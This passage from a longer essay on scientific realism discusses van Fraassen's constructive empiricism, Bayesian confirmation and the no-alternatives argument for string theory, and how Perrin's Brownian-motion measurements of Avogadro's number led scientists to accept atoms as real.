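In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen defends *constructive empiricism*, an attitude to science that goes no further than the as-if reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he holds that science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*, which means that what they imply about observable things is true. On his view, accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work within it. A scientist who accepts atomic theory can therefore use atoms to explain things without believing that atoms exist.

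Unlike the older instrumentalists, van Fraassen takes talk of atoms literally, so he thinks there is a fact about whether atoms exist. But he counts as observable only what people can perceive without instruments. Someone looking through a microscope sees an image, and can accept the theory of cells without believing that the image is of a cell. So better measurements do not persuade him that unobservable things exist. When Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron, realists thought he had discovered something about electrons. In van Fraassen's view, Millikan found a regularity in observable things and filled in a number that the theory had left open.

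In *Should the Empiricist be a Constructive Empiricist?*, Alspector-Kelly reconstructs the main argument for stopping there, which is that no observation could support a theory's truth over its empirical adequacy. A true theory must be empirically adequate, but an adequate theory may be false, so truth is less probable than adequacy. Anyone who believes the theory is true therefore takes an extra risk without any extra evidence. In the rat example, the as-if reading has a probability of 0.87 and the map has a probability of 0.65. Glymour thought this inequality was a problem for Bayesians, since it seems to make theories "a gratuitous risk".

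The argument from risk does not single out empirical adequacy, though. An empirically adequate theory must be right about every observable event, including future events and ones nobody will ever witness. Believing only that the theory fits what people will in fact observe would be safer, and believing nothing beyond the observations themselves would be safer still. Van Fraassen replies that everyone who goes beyond the evidence has to set a boundary somewhere, and that taking one risk does not oblige a person to take a larger one. Alspector-Kelly accepts that this makes van Fraassen's boundary permissible, but not that empiricists must prefer it to the realist's. Nobody can observe Australopithecus, an extinct relative of ours, but fossils give us evidence of it. In much the same way, the jiggling of smoke particles seems to give us evidence of the particles, too small to see, that hit them.

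### Explanation and priors

Realists usually answer that a theory's truth would explain its success. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. Van Fraassen compared theories to species under natural selection. Scientists discard theories that fail, so we should expect the surviving ones to fit the observable regularities, whether or not they are true. This explains why scientists now hold successful theories, but it is less clear that it explains why a given theory keeps succeeding in experiments that nobody had in mind when choosing it.

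Many realists rely on *inference to the best explanation*, the rule that one should believe the best available explanation. Van Fraassen objected that all the available explanations may be bad. He also argued that the rule conflicts with Bayes's theorem. The theorem already determines how much the evidence changes each hypothesis's probability, so a person who gives good explanations extra probability ends up with incoherent probabilities.

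A realist can avoid the incoherence by taking explanation into account earlier, in the priors. In the rat example, the lookalike isn't a map but matches one in every recording and every run. That looks like a remarkable coincidence, which is a reason to give the lookalike a prior much lower than 0.05. The evidence will never shift the ratio between the map and the lookalike, but if the ratio starts at a thousand to one, it already strongly favors the map.

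It is unclear what could justify such a ratio. Van Fraassen thought it "surely absurd" to suppose that the world is more likely to be simple than complicated, and he pointed out that false theories often explain well, as Newton's theory of gravity explained the tides. There is also some evidence that people overrate simplicity. In an experiment by Tania Lombrozo, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants chose between one disease and a combination of two as the cause of a patient's symptoms. A majority chose the combination only when they were told it was ten times as common as the single disease. Glymour was also sceptical of priors that favour simple laws, because simple relations between measured quantities, such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion, have usually turned out to be approximate.

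These are good objections to a general rule that simpler theories are more probable. They have less force when background knowledge about a particular case sets the prior, just as Lombrozo's participants could have relied on the figures for how common the diseases were. Biologists may know several ways a brain could store a map and none in which it could imitate one perfectly. A thorough constructive empiricist will say that this background knowledge is also only as-if knowledge, and probability theory cannot refute this because it does not supply priors.

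Van Fraassen accepts, however, that realists may rationally believe more than the evidence requires. He offers constructive empiricism as an account of what science aims at, rather than a rule about what anyone may believe. The philosopher Penelope Maddy finds this puzzling. In *On the question of realism* (2020), she imagines an inquirer who is asked why she believes in atoms, cites the experimental evidence, and regards the question as settled. Van Fraassen says the inquirer has missed the point, which was about the aim of science. But he also admits the debate would be moot if evidence could establish that unobservable things exist, and Maddy thinks it can and has. She does not rely on inference to the best explanation. In her view, a place in the best scientific theory is not enough, because atoms had one for some time before experiments fully confirmed them.

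### Idle parts

Botha points out that support for a theory does not automatically extend to whatever one adds to it. This is related to what philosophers call the *tacking problem*. If a theory H entails an observation, so does H combined with any unrelated claim X. The old view that an observation confirms whatever entails it therefore implies that the observation also confirms the combination.

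The problem remains when we switch to probabilities. Suppose we add the claim about rain in Paris tomorrow to M1, the rat's map, and give the rain a probability of 0.5, independent of anything about the rat. The combined claim starts at 0.1. After the runs from the usual and new starting points, it rises to about 0.44, entirely because the map has become more probable. The probability of rain is still 0.5.

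Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, call X an irrelevant conjunct when the evidence is as probable on H and X together as on H alone. They prove that the evidence still confirms the combination, but less than it confirms H. This holds if we measure confirmation by the difference between the new probability and the old one, or by the likelihood ratio between a hypothesis and its negation, but not if we divide the new probability by the old one. In the rat example, the likelihood ratio for the two runs together is 27 for the map alone and about 7 for the map with the rain, while dividing the new probability by the old one gives about 4.4 for both. Maher (2004), in *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction*, thinks no such repair is necessary, because the intuition that the evidence doesn't confirm the combination is wrong.

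For someone deciding what to believe, support for the combination matters less than support for the added part, and the probability of rain in Paris stays at 0.5. The same problem arises for added details that are harder to spot. If a theory says that the rat's map has north at the top, and no experiment depends on this, success in the maze supports the map but gives no reason to prefer north at the top to south. Psillos thought that the material nature of caloric was such a detail, while Chang thought that the theory's successes depended on it.

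A claim can meet Hawthorne and Fitelson's definition of an irrelevant conjunct and still gain support from the evidence. In their example, if a coin is fair, a first toss of heads tells us nothing more about the second toss, but the probability that the second toss will be heads still depends on whether the coin is fair. An instrumentalist might argue that the existence of a posit is always an idle part, because given the as-if reading, the claim that the rat really has a map adds nothing to what anyone should expect to observe. That claim does meet the definition, but it is related to the as-if reading in much the way that the second toss is related to the coin's fairness. The as-if reading must be true if the rat has a map, but without a map it would be true only because of a lookalike. That is why the two runs raised the probability of the map so much and left the probability of rain unchanged.

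Glymour described another way to add idle parts to a theory, which he called "deoccamizing" it. One replaces a single quantity throughout the theory with a combination of new ones that nobody can measure separately. For example, someone could replace each distance in the rat's map with the sum of two distances. The new theory entails the same observations, so its likelihood is the same, yet scientists do not regard the observations as evidence for it. Glymour doubted that Bayesians could explain this by giving such theories low priors, because whether a quantity is superfluous depends on what evidence people happen to have. He concluded that a theory of evidence needs a separate test of whether the evidence is relevant to each part of a theory.

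### When nobody can test the posit

All the evidence discussed so far has come from testing a theory's predictions. String theory posits that the fundamental particles are tiny vibrating strings, but present experiments fall far short of the energies at which physicists could look for characteristic signs of them. Some physicists are still quite confident in the theory, partly because they have looked hard for an alternative and found none. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) set out to prove that failing to find an alternative can be evidence for a theory.

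A failure to find alternatives is not something that string theory predicts, so it has no likelihood on the theory in the ordinary way. Dawid and colleagues connect the two through the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. An alternative here is a theory that meets the same theoretical requirements, fits the existing data and makes different predictions about future experiments. If there are few alternatives, scientists are less likely to find one, and the theory they already have is more likely to be adequate. The argument makes five assumptions:

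- For someone who knows how many alternatives exist, the failure to find one has no further bearing on whether the theory is adequate.
- The number of alternatives is independent of how difficult the problem is. "Difficulty" here includes the limits of the scientists' abilities and resources.
- At a given difficulty, failure is never more probable when there are more alternatives. For a given number of alternatives, failure is never less probable when the problem is harder.
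- The theory is never more likely to be adequate when there are more alternatives.
- For at least two numbers of alternatives that both have some probability, the smaller one makes failure strictly more probable at some level of difficulty, and also makes adequacy strictly more probable.

It follows that P(T | F) > P(T), where T is the claim that the theory is empirically adequate and F is the failure to find an alternative. The proof comes down to one equation:

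P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) = ½ Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ)

Here yᵢ is the probability that there are exactly i alternatives, dⱼ the probability that the difficulty is j, tᵢ the probability of T given i alternatives, and fᵢⱼ the probability of F given i alternatives and difficulty j. The sum covers every difficulty and every pair of different numbers i and k. Both brackets are at least zero when i is smaller than k and at most zero when i is larger, so their product is never negative. The last assumption ensures that at least one product is positive. Dawid and colleagues extend the result to people who think there may be infinitely many alternatives but are not certain of it.

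### How much the failure shows

The theorem guarantees that the theory's probability increases, but not that it increases by much. Suppose there are either no alternatives or four, with equal probability, and the theory has a 0.8 chance of being adequate if there are none and a 0.2 chance if there are four. Its overall probability of being adequate is then 0.5. Suppose also that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If there are four alternatives, scientists will fail to find any with probability 0.1 if the problem is easy and 0.9 if it is hard. If there are none, they are certain to fail. When they report finding none, the probability that the theory is adequate rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but the probability that the problem is hard rises more, from 0.5 to 0.63.

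Dawid and colleagues recognize this weakness. The failure to find an alternative may confirm the claim that the problem is too complicated for present-day science more than it confirms the theory. It also supports the theory less for someone who already suspected the problem was that hard. If the problem in the example has a 0.9 chance of being that hard from the start, the theory's probability rises only from 0.5 to 0.53. A physicist who wants to use the argument therefore has to show that the search would probably have found an alternative if one existed. Dellsén makes a related point in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, where he argues that the chance of a scientific theory having an undiscovered rival depends on how the scientific community is organized and how long the theory has been around. The argument would be stronger with a large community whose members pursue different ideas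 than with one in which nearly everybody works on the same theory.

History gives some reason to doubt that scientists search well enough for alternative theories. Kyle Stanford has argued that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that their successors came to accept, and that today's scientists are probably in the same position. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record of science*, defends Stanford's argument against the charge that it merely repeats the older complaint that most past theories were false. Stanford's argument directly challenges the no-alternatives argument, in which the failure to conceive of a rival counts as evidence.

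Critics have also questioned the assumptions. A problem may be hard precisely because it has few solutions, so it is not obvious that difficulty is independent of the number of alternatives, as the proof requires. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, picked out this assumption and proved a more general version of the theorem. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objected that the proof can convince only empiricists who already believe that a theory can gain support without being tested.

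The philosopher Tushar Menon argued in 2019 that the failure to find alternatives is significant evidence only if one chooses implausible priors for the number of alternatives. In the example with equal chances of an easy and a hard problem, if the probability that there are no alternatives starts at 0.05 instead of 0.5, the theory's probability rises only from 0.23 to about 0.26. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2020) that people can plausibly hold the necessary priors in a successful field of research.

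That answer makes the argument depend on a field's record. Dawid and colleagues had already proposed a "meta-inductive" argument, in which scientists estimate the number of alternatives from the success of similar theories in the same research programme. They also describe how physicists relied on a no-alternatives argument for the Higgs mechanism, which explains how particles acquire mass. Physicists had believed since the 1980s that nothing else would account for their data, and they were confident that the Large Hadron Collider would find signs of the mechanism, though they did not claim to know which of several versions was right. Under the meta-inductive argument, such a success would support string theory only to the extent that string theory resembles the Higgs mechanism. The Higgs mechanism belonged to a programme whose theories physicists had often been able to test.

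The physicist Carlo Rovelli thinks that string theory shows the danger of the whole approach. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), he points out that Bayesians say any evidence in favour of a claim "confirms" it, however weak, while most scientists use the word for something much stronger. He complains that some string theorists were glad to hear that their theory had plenty of confirmation in the Bayesian sense when it had none in the ordinary sense. The theorem does not justify that reaction, since an increase in probability from 0.23 to 0.26 would satisfy it.

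Rovelli also disputes the premise that there are no alternatives. According to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), he thinks string theory seems to lack alternatives only to people who share certain assumptions. Dawid and most string theorists think the premise holds unusually well for string theory. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) adds that careful scientists rarely say a theory is more likely to be true because nobody has found an alternative, and tend instead to call it the best of the alternatives or, with some disappointment, the only option left.

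Even a physicist who accepted every assumption would not have an argument that strings exist. Dawid and colleagues treat theories that make the same predictions as one theory, and their conclusion is about empirical adequacy rather than truth. They do this because one can always invent infinitely many theories that no observation could tell apart from the original, and the theorem fails for anyone who is certain that there are infinitely many alternatives. The failure to find a rival could support at most the as-if reading, on which future experiments will turn out as they would if there were strings. To conclude that strings exist, a physicist would need the same kind of prior against lookalikes as the researchers with the rat.

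## How atoms came to be accepted as real

For most of the nineteenth century, atomic theory explained a good deal of chemistry, but nobody could reliably say what an atom weighed. A few chemists wanted to do without atoms, but by about 1911 nearly all the doubters had accepted that atoms were real. Historians usually credit this change to the French physicist Jean Perrin, who from 1908 counted and tracked tiny grains of resin under a microscope. Philosophers still disagree about whether he showed that molecules exist or only completed the theory that posits them.

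### What chemists could not measure

John Dalton's atomic theory, published in 1808, held that each element consists of identical atoms, which join in fixed combinations to make compounds. This explained why elements combine in fixed proportions by weight. It also implied that when two elements form more than one compound, the amounts of one that combine with a fixed amount of the other are in simple whole-number ratios. Chemists soon confirmed this.

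Van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, points out that atomic theory had three main quantities: the proportions in which elements combine, the number of atoms of each element in a molecule, and the relative weights of the atoms. Any two fix the third, but chemists could measure only the proportions. Water, for example, contains eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. If a water molecule has one atom of each, an oxygen atom weighs eight times as much as a hydrogen atom, but if it has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, the ratio is sixteen. Dalton assumed the simplest formula, and the chemist William Wollaston complained in 1814 that such decisions were "purely theoretical".

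Chemists could even use the formulas without believing in atoms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century*, the chemist Jöns Jakob Berzelius argued that Dalton's atoms had no testable consequences in the chemistry of the time beyond those of the laws of combination. He took H₂O to mean only that water contains two standard weights of hydrogen for every one of oxygen.

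To get further, chemists added hypotheses. Amedeo Avogadro proposed in 1811 that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules, so chemists could compare the weights of two gases' molecules by weighing equal volumes. In 1819 Pierre Dulong and Alexis Petit proposed that the atoms of every element have the same heat capacity, so chemists could work out relative atomic weights from measurements of heat. With more than one way to find the weights, chemists could now get conflicting results. In the 1820s Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour and could not get consistent atomic weights from them. We now know that a molecule of mercury vapour is a single atom while a molecule of sulphur vapour has several, so the relative weights of the atoms cannot be read directly from the densities. In a lecture of 1836, Dumas said that if he had his way he would "erase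 the word 'atom' from science", because it went "beyond the realm of experiment".

Dumas had been trying to improve the atomic theory, and he gave up on it because his measurements were inconsistent. Philosophers often quote his remark to show that he was hostile to anything unobservable. But van Fraassen also quotes the sentence before it, in which Dumas says that what chemists call atoms are really groups of molecules. Somebody who rejected unobservable things on principle would not have said that.

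By about 1860 organic chemists had settled on a nearly unique set of formulas, mostly by studying which elements could replace which in a compound. These formulas fixed the relative weights of atoms, but not the actual weight of any atom. Chen and Hricko (2023), in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*, quote Perrin's later observation that the laws and formulas of chemistry would stay the same if all atoms became a thousand times smaller, or even infinitely small, making matter continuous. The missing quantity was *Avogadro's number*, N, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as two grams of hydrogen. Dividing the weight of that amount by N gives the weight of one molecule.

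### The trouble with heat

Physicists estimated N more closely using the kinetic theory of gases, which treats heat as the motion of molecules. The theory predicted, to most people's surprise, that a gas's viscosity (its resistance to flow) does not depend on its density, and experiments confirmed this. Physicists could also use measured viscosities to estimate N at about 62 × 10²². Perrin put the likely error at 30 per cent, because the calculation relied on simplifying assumptions, such as treating molecules as spheres.

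The theory also made a prediction that failed. Warming a gas takes more heat when it is free to expand than when it is in a sealed container, because an expanding gas uses some of the energy to push outwards. According to the kinetic theory, molecules share their energy equally among the independent ways in which they can move. If there are n of these, the ratio between the two amounts of heat is (n + 2)/n. A smooth, hard ball can move in three independent directions, so n is 3 and the ratio should be about 1.67, but experimenters measured about 1.4.

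A ratio of 1.4 corresponds to n = 5, which fits a dumbbell that can also tumble in two ways. But gases emit and absorb light of particular colours, so physicists inferred that their molecules also vibrate. Vibration would increase n and make the predicted ratio too low. James Clerk Maxwell, one of the theory's founders, wrote in 1860 that the discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis". The solution eventually came from quantum mechanics, in which molecules do not share energy equally among all their motions.

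Some opponents of atomic theory had a successful alternative in thermodynamics, the general study of heat and work, which required no assumptions about what matter consists of. By the late nineteenth century chemists could use it to predict the direction in which a reaction would go, which atomic theory had never allowed them to do. The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald thought that science should proceed in this way and avoid hypotheses like atoms. He was not an instrumentalist about everything unobserved, though. Van Fraassen notes that supporters of "energetics", the programme Ostwald defended, treated energy as a real thing and kept positing new kinds of it to deal with particular cases. Both sides posited things that nobody could observe and had to show how to connect them with measurements.

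Perrin wrote in 1901 that whether matter is continuous was a question of "taste". Ten years later he thought he and others had settled it by experiment.

### Counting grains

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown noticed that tiny particles in water jiggle irregularly. The movement never stops. In *Atoms* (1916), Perrin mentions that it continues even in drops of liquid that have been inside quartz crystals for thousands of years. The kinetic theory explains the movement as the result of molecules constantly striking each particle from all sides. If the particle is small enough, the blows do not quite cancel out.

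Another French physicist, Louis-Georges Gouy, tested other explanations in the 1880s. *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire* (Perrin, 1909) recounts that the movement continued at night in a country basement, so traffic was not causing it. Neighbouring particles moved independently, which ruled out currents in the water. Reducing the light to a thousandth of its strength also made no difference.

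Molecules were now the best explanation available, but Perrin still called them "a hypothesis only" and wanted a quantitative test. Scientists already knew that dissolved molecules exert the same pressure as a gas would, whatever their size. Perrin wondered whether grains big enough to see would do so too. If they did, they would thin out with height as the atmosphere does, because gravity pulls them down while the Brownian movement scatters them. Each equal step upwards would reduce their number in the same proportion, according to the formula

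ln(n₀/n) = NwH/(RT), where w = V(D − d)g

Here n₀ is the number of grains per unit volume at one level, n is the number at a height H above it, and ln is the natural logarithm. R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. A grain's effective weight, w, is its weight minus the upward push of the liquid. It depends on the grain's volume V, its density D, the liquid's density d, and gravitational acceleration g. Perrin could measure or look up everything in the formula except N.

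Perrin could weigh the grains, and from their weight he could work out the weight of a molecule. Air becomes half as dense with every six kilometres of height. In one of his emulsions (liquids with fine grains suspended in them), the number of grains fell by about half with every six thousandths of a millimetre of height, a distance a billion times shorter. So a grain's effective weight had to be about a billion times the weight of an air molecule.

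Perrin made his grains from gamboge, a yellow plant resin that forms tiny spheres when dissolved in alcohol and mixed with water. To get spheres of equal size, he had to spin the mixture in a centrifuge repeatedly. After several months, a kilogram of gamboge yielded a few tenths of a gram of suitable grains. He measured their radius in three ways: lining grains up in rows, counting the grains in a known mass, and timing how fast a cloud of them sank. For his best emulsions, the three results differed by less than 1 per cent.

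Perrin could not count hundreds of jiggling grains at once, so he used a pinhole to narrow the microscope's view until he saw no more than five or six. He let in light at regular intervals and wrote down the number he saw each time. In one series he counted 13,000 grains, with a radius of 0.212 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), at four equally spaced levels. Their concentrations were in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12. A constant ratio between successive levels would give about 100, 48, 23 and 11.1.

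This series gave N as 70.5 × 10²², and another with more uniform grains gave 68.2 × 10²². Perrin then used grains of mastic, a different resin, and varied the grains' volume by a factor of 50 and the temperature from −9 °C to 60 °C. He also replaced the water with a glycerine mixture 125 times as viscous, in which the grains gathered at the top instead of the bottom. N stayed between 65 and 72 × 10²².

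The modern value of N is 60.2 × 10²², so Perrin's best figure was about 13 per cent too high. But as he pointed out, nobody had known beforehand that the result would be anywhere near the right size. If the grains had all sunk to the bottom, the formula would have given an infinite value for N, and if they had stayed evenly spread, it would have given zero.

### How far a grain travels

Perrin's second main experiment tested a theory Albert Einstein had published in 1905. Earlier researchers had tried to measure a grain's speed by following its path, but a grain changes direction far too often to be followed, and the speeds they found implied energies about 100,000 times too small. Einstein instead considered the straight-line distance between a grain's positions at the start and end of a given time.

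If the movement is completely irregular, the average of the square of this distance, measured along one horizontal axis, grows in proportion to the time t:

mean x² = 2Ct

C is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how fast the grains spread out. One can find it by considering a column of grains that has stopped changing. Gravity makes each grain sink at an average speed of w/(6πηa), where a is its radius and η is the viscosity of the liquid. Diffusion must carry grains upwards just as fast, towards the levels where there are fewer of them. The height formula determines how steeply their number falls, and when we use it to balance the two movements, the weight w cancels out:

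C = RT/(6πηaN), and therefore mean x² = RTt/(3πηaN)

A drawing by Perrin, which eCampusOntario reproduces, shows the positions of three grains at intervals of 30 seconds. Each had a radius of 0.52 micrometres. Suppose that the water was at 20 °C, so that T is 293 kelvins and η is about 0.001 pascal-seconds, and take N from the experiment with height. Then

mean x² = (8.314 × 293 × 30) / (3π × 0.001 × 0.52 × 10⁻⁶ × 68.2 × 10²²) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹ square metres

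The square root is about 4.7 micrometres, or one and a half squares on Perrin's drawing. A grain should typically move only twice as far in two minutes as in 30 seconds. If N were a hundred times larger, a grain would typically move less than its own radius in 30 seconds.

Perrin did the calculation in reverse, measuring the displacements and working out N. Chen and Hricko report that he used grains of very different sizes and liquids of very different viscosities, and got values between 55 × 10²² and 72 × 10²². He also tested Einstein's formula for how grains rotate, which gave a similar value.

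The two main experiments depend on different measurements. Only the first formula uses height and density, and only the second uses time and viscosity, so an error in the viscosity would have made the results disagree. But both formulas assume that a grain has the same average energy of motion as a molecule. The experiments most directly measure the energy of the grains, and a sceptic could accept that figure while denying that molecules exist.

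It was therefore important that physicists could also find N without using grains. An electric current must carry a fixed charge F to release a standard amount of hydrogen from a compound. If each hydrogen ion carries a single unit of charge e, then N = F/e, and Robert Millikan's measurements of e gave about 61 × 10²². Max Planck had already obtained about 62 × 10²² from the spectrum of heat radiation. Physicists could also find N by comparing the brightness of the sky with that of direct sunlight, using Lord Rayleigh's theory that the sky is blue because air molecules scatter sunlight. Perrin eventually listed thirteen methods, including several that used radioactivity, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy their results agreed about as well as their accuracy allowed.

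### Determinability and concordance

Van Fraassen uses two requirements from the mathematician Hermann Weyl to explain what Perrin achieved. *Determinability* means that measurements can, under some conditions, fix the value of each important quantity in a theory. *Concordance* means that different ways of fixing the value give the same result. A theory that meets both requirements has what van Fraassen calls *empirical grounding*. Dalton's theory lacked determinability, because chemists could measure only one of its three quantities. Concordance failed with Dumas's vapours and the measurements of specific heat.

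The measurements can depend on the theory itself. Followers of Descartes objected that Newton's masses and forces were mysterious "occult qualities", and Newtonians answered by showing how to measure them. For example, if two masses, M and m, hang from a string over a pulley, the heavier one, M, falls with an acceleration of g(M − m)/(M + m), so measuring the acceleration gives the ratio of the masses. But this measures mass only if the apparatus obeys Newton's laws, so a follower of Descartes could object that the argument was circular.

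Perrin's calculations are open to the same complaint, because N is a number of molecules only if the kinetic theory is roughly right. Achinstein (1994), in *Jean Perrin and molecular reality*, asks how Perrin can avoid arguing in a circle when he seems to assume that molecules exist. Part of the answer comes from Clark Glymour, the critic of Bayesian explanations of science, who required that the same measurements could have had different results that would have refuted the hypothesis, even when the theory is used to connect the quantities in the same way.

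Van Fraassen illustrates this with the gas law PV = RT, treating R as an unknown constant. If a first reading gives a pressure of 2, a volume of 3 and a temperature of 30, in some units, then R must be 0.2. This reading does not test the law, because any three numbers would have given some value for R. A second reading, with a pressure of 3, a volume of 1 and a temperature of 15, gives 0.2 again. If the temperature had been 11, R would have been about 0.27, and no single value would have fitted both readings. The second reading is therefore evidence for the law, even though we used the law to calculate R.

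In full, Glymour's condition says that evidence E is relevant to a hypothesis H, relative to a theory K, if there is another possible outcome of the same measurements, E′, and a part of the theory, J, such that

- K, E and H can all be true together;
- J and E′ can both be true;
- if J and E are true, H must be true;
- if J and E′ are true, H must be false.

In the gas example, H is the gas law, and J can be empty because we can tell from the readings alone whether a single value of R fits them all.

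Perrin's first value for N was like the first reading of the gas, because almost any thinning of the grains would have given some value for N. He tested whether N was a constant by changing the grains and the liquid, and by calculating it from the grains' displacements, since each of these could have given a different value. Van Fraassen accepts that Glymour's condition may not exclude every form of circularity, but the condition does answer the objection that Perrin's theory guaranteed his result.

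Even so, scientists can measure a quantity that is not what their theory says it is, as Lavoisier did with caloric. This does not undermine van Fraassen's view, because he does not offer empirical grounding as proof that a posit exists.

### What Perrin showed

In van Fraassen's view, Perrin completed the empirical grounding of the kinetic theory, and it was mostly philosophers who turned this into a story about whether molecules exist. He observes that Perrin took it for granted from the start that matter consists of particles. He also cites the end of Perrin's memoir. If one phenomenon gives N = f(a, a′, …) and another gives N = g(b, b′, …), where the letters in brackets are measurable quantities, then one can write

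f(a, a′, …) = g(b, b′, …)

Eliminating Avogadro's number, N, leaves an equation between "evident realities" alone. Perrin's example relates Brownian movement to the decay of radium. An instrumentalist can accept this equation without believing in atoms.

But an instrumentalist would have had no reason to expect the equation. The jiggling of resin in water seems to have no connection with radium unless both depend on the number of particles in a given amount of matter. The philosopher Wesley Salmon based his argument for molecules on this point, holding that such agreement between independent experiments would be an extraordinary coincidence unless it had a common cause. His argument is stronger for the agreement between the grains and radium than for the agreement between Perrin's two experiments with grains, which the energy of the grains is enough to explain.

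Stathis Psillos, whose account Chen and Hricko summarize, puts the case in terms of probability. The agreement on N was very improbable if there were no atoms, and the prior probability of atoms was not very low, because researchers had already ruled out other explanations of Brownian movement. The prior matters because a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises a prior probability of 0.1 to about 0.99, but raises a prior of one in a million to only about 0.001. Like any other evidence, the agreement could not rule out something other than atoms that would produce all the same measurements.

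Peter Achinstein's version begins by eliminating alternatives. Researchers had excluded other possible causes of Brownian movement, such as vibrations and currents, and Perrin's measurements were very probable if molecules were the cause. Elimination can rule out only causes people have thought of, which is also a weakness of the no-alternatives argument for string theory. But Perrin was in a better position than string theorists, because an overlooked cause would also have had to explain why his value for N matched those from gases and electrolysis.

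Penelope Maddy argues that atomic theory already fitted the observations before Einstein and Perrin, and that their work gave the claim that atoms exist a new status. Van Fraassen objects that the theory did not fit the observations. It gave the wrong specific heats, and Perrin modelled molecules as hard, elastic balls, although physicists already had reason to think that model was wrong.

Van Fraassen is right about the history, but that history also creates a difficulty for him. Scientists such as Ostwald said they had come to believe in molecules when they knew that the kinetic theory made false predictions. So they can't just have been accepting the theory as empirically adequate. They seem to have believed that molecules existed and that the theory was wrong about some of their properties. Van Fraassen replies that scientists do not usually distinguish between believing that there are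 atoms and thinking that atomic theory is the right direction for physics. That may be true of some scientists, but Perrin wrote that the "objective reality of the molecules therefore becomes hard to deny", and van Fraassen concedes that Perrin's words encourage the interpretation he rejects.

Alan Chalmers deals with the false predictions by dividing the theory into parts and asking which parts the evidence supported. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that Perrin's calculation from height required only the central assumptions of the kinetic theory, that molecules move randomly and share energy equally. Unlike the estimate from viscosity, it did not depend on the molecules' shape. Ostwald gave this as his reason for changing his mind. But the false prediction about specific heats follows from the same central assumptions. It is false because the molecules' vibrations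 do not get an equal share of the energy. Equal sharing still holds well for movement from place to place, which was all that Perrin's calculation needed, so Chalmers can say that the theory was strictly false but that this part of it was roughly right.

Robert Hudson denies that agreement between methods was what mattered. He thinks Perrin trusted the value from the emulsions most and used it to check Einstein's formulas. That fits the order in which Perrin worked, but not his reaction to the first emulsion results. Perrin wrote in *Atoms* that he felt "the liveliest emotion" when he found the same numbers that the kinetic theory had given.

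Chen and Hricko conclude, more narrowly, that Perrin's experiments justified belief in molecules only as separate, unobservable particles with a definite number in each standard amount. The experiments did not show that atoms are indivisible or that all atoms of an element are identical, and both claims turned out to be false. Chen and Hricko think that different kinds of posit call for different criteria of reality, and that a good criterion for separate particles is whether experimenters can count how many there are in a given amount of a substance. Perrin could do this for molecules, but he could not manipulate them, so Ian Hacking's criterion, which requires manipulation, does not apply. They add that nobody ever counted the particles of caloric or phlogiston in a given amount of anything.

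This is the most defensible account of how much Perrin established, and it explains how belief in atoms could survive such large changes in atomic theory. Its one weakness is Chen and Hricko's claim that Perrin used the kinetic theory only as an instrument and that his experiments did not confirm it. Perrin's calculation counts molecules only if molecules and grains have roughly the same average energy, as the theory says. So to justify their minimal belief in molecules, Chen and Hricko need something like Chalmers's claim that part of the theory was roughly true.

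### Evidence from things larger than molecules

Nobody saw a molecule in any of these experiments. Perrin recorded the numbers and positions of resin grains, which he could see only with a microscope, so even the grains were unobservable by van Fraassen's standard. The grains were still far larger than molecules. Perrin estimated that N grains would weigh about 100,000 tons, whereas N hydrogen molecules weigh two grams. This evidence was concrete, because it tied the posit to a definite number, but it was not low-level, because it concerned the behaviour of things much larger than the posit.

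It was also discriminating evidence, because Brownian movement counted against the strict form of thermodynamics that Ostwald's side relied on. According to the second law of thermodynamics, nobody can get work out of the heat of surroundings that are all at one temperature. Yet a grain denser than water sometimes rises by itself. In the kinetic theory, the energy to lift it comes from the heat of the water, and the second law only states what is overwhelmingly probable. Such exceptions are common for a microscopic grain but practically impossible for anything larger. Perrin calculated that a one-kilogram brick hanging from a rope would need far longer than the age of the universe to have an even chance of rising to the next storey.

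Maxwell and others had said for decades that the second law was only approximate. But Perrin pointed out that as long as their argument relied on invisible molecules, a defender of the strict law could deny that the molecules existed. That denial was no longer reasonable once anyone with a microscope could watch a grain rise. A critic would have had to find another source for the energy that lifted it, and nobody did.

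## Detecting and manipulating unobserved things

Perrin could count molecules, but he could not use them to act on other things. In 1983 the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that we should believe in an unobserved thing once experimenters can use it in this way. He thought that arguments from a theory's success would never settle whether its posits exist, but that an experimenter who uses electrons as tools cannot help believing that electrons are real.

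### Electrons as tools

Hacking's best-known example is an experiment a friend described to him. The experimenters were looking for quarks, the supposed constituents of protons and neutrons, whose electric charges are one-third or two-thirds the size of the electron's. They suspended a small ball of superconducting niobium in a magnetic field and gradually changed its charge. Changing the charge by one electron's worth at a time would eventually bring an ordinary ball to exactly zero, but a ball with a loose quark on it would always miss zero by at least a third of a unit. When Hacking asked how they changed the charge, his friend said they sprayed the ball with electrons to decrease it, or with positrons, the electron's positively charged counterparts, to increase it. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real".

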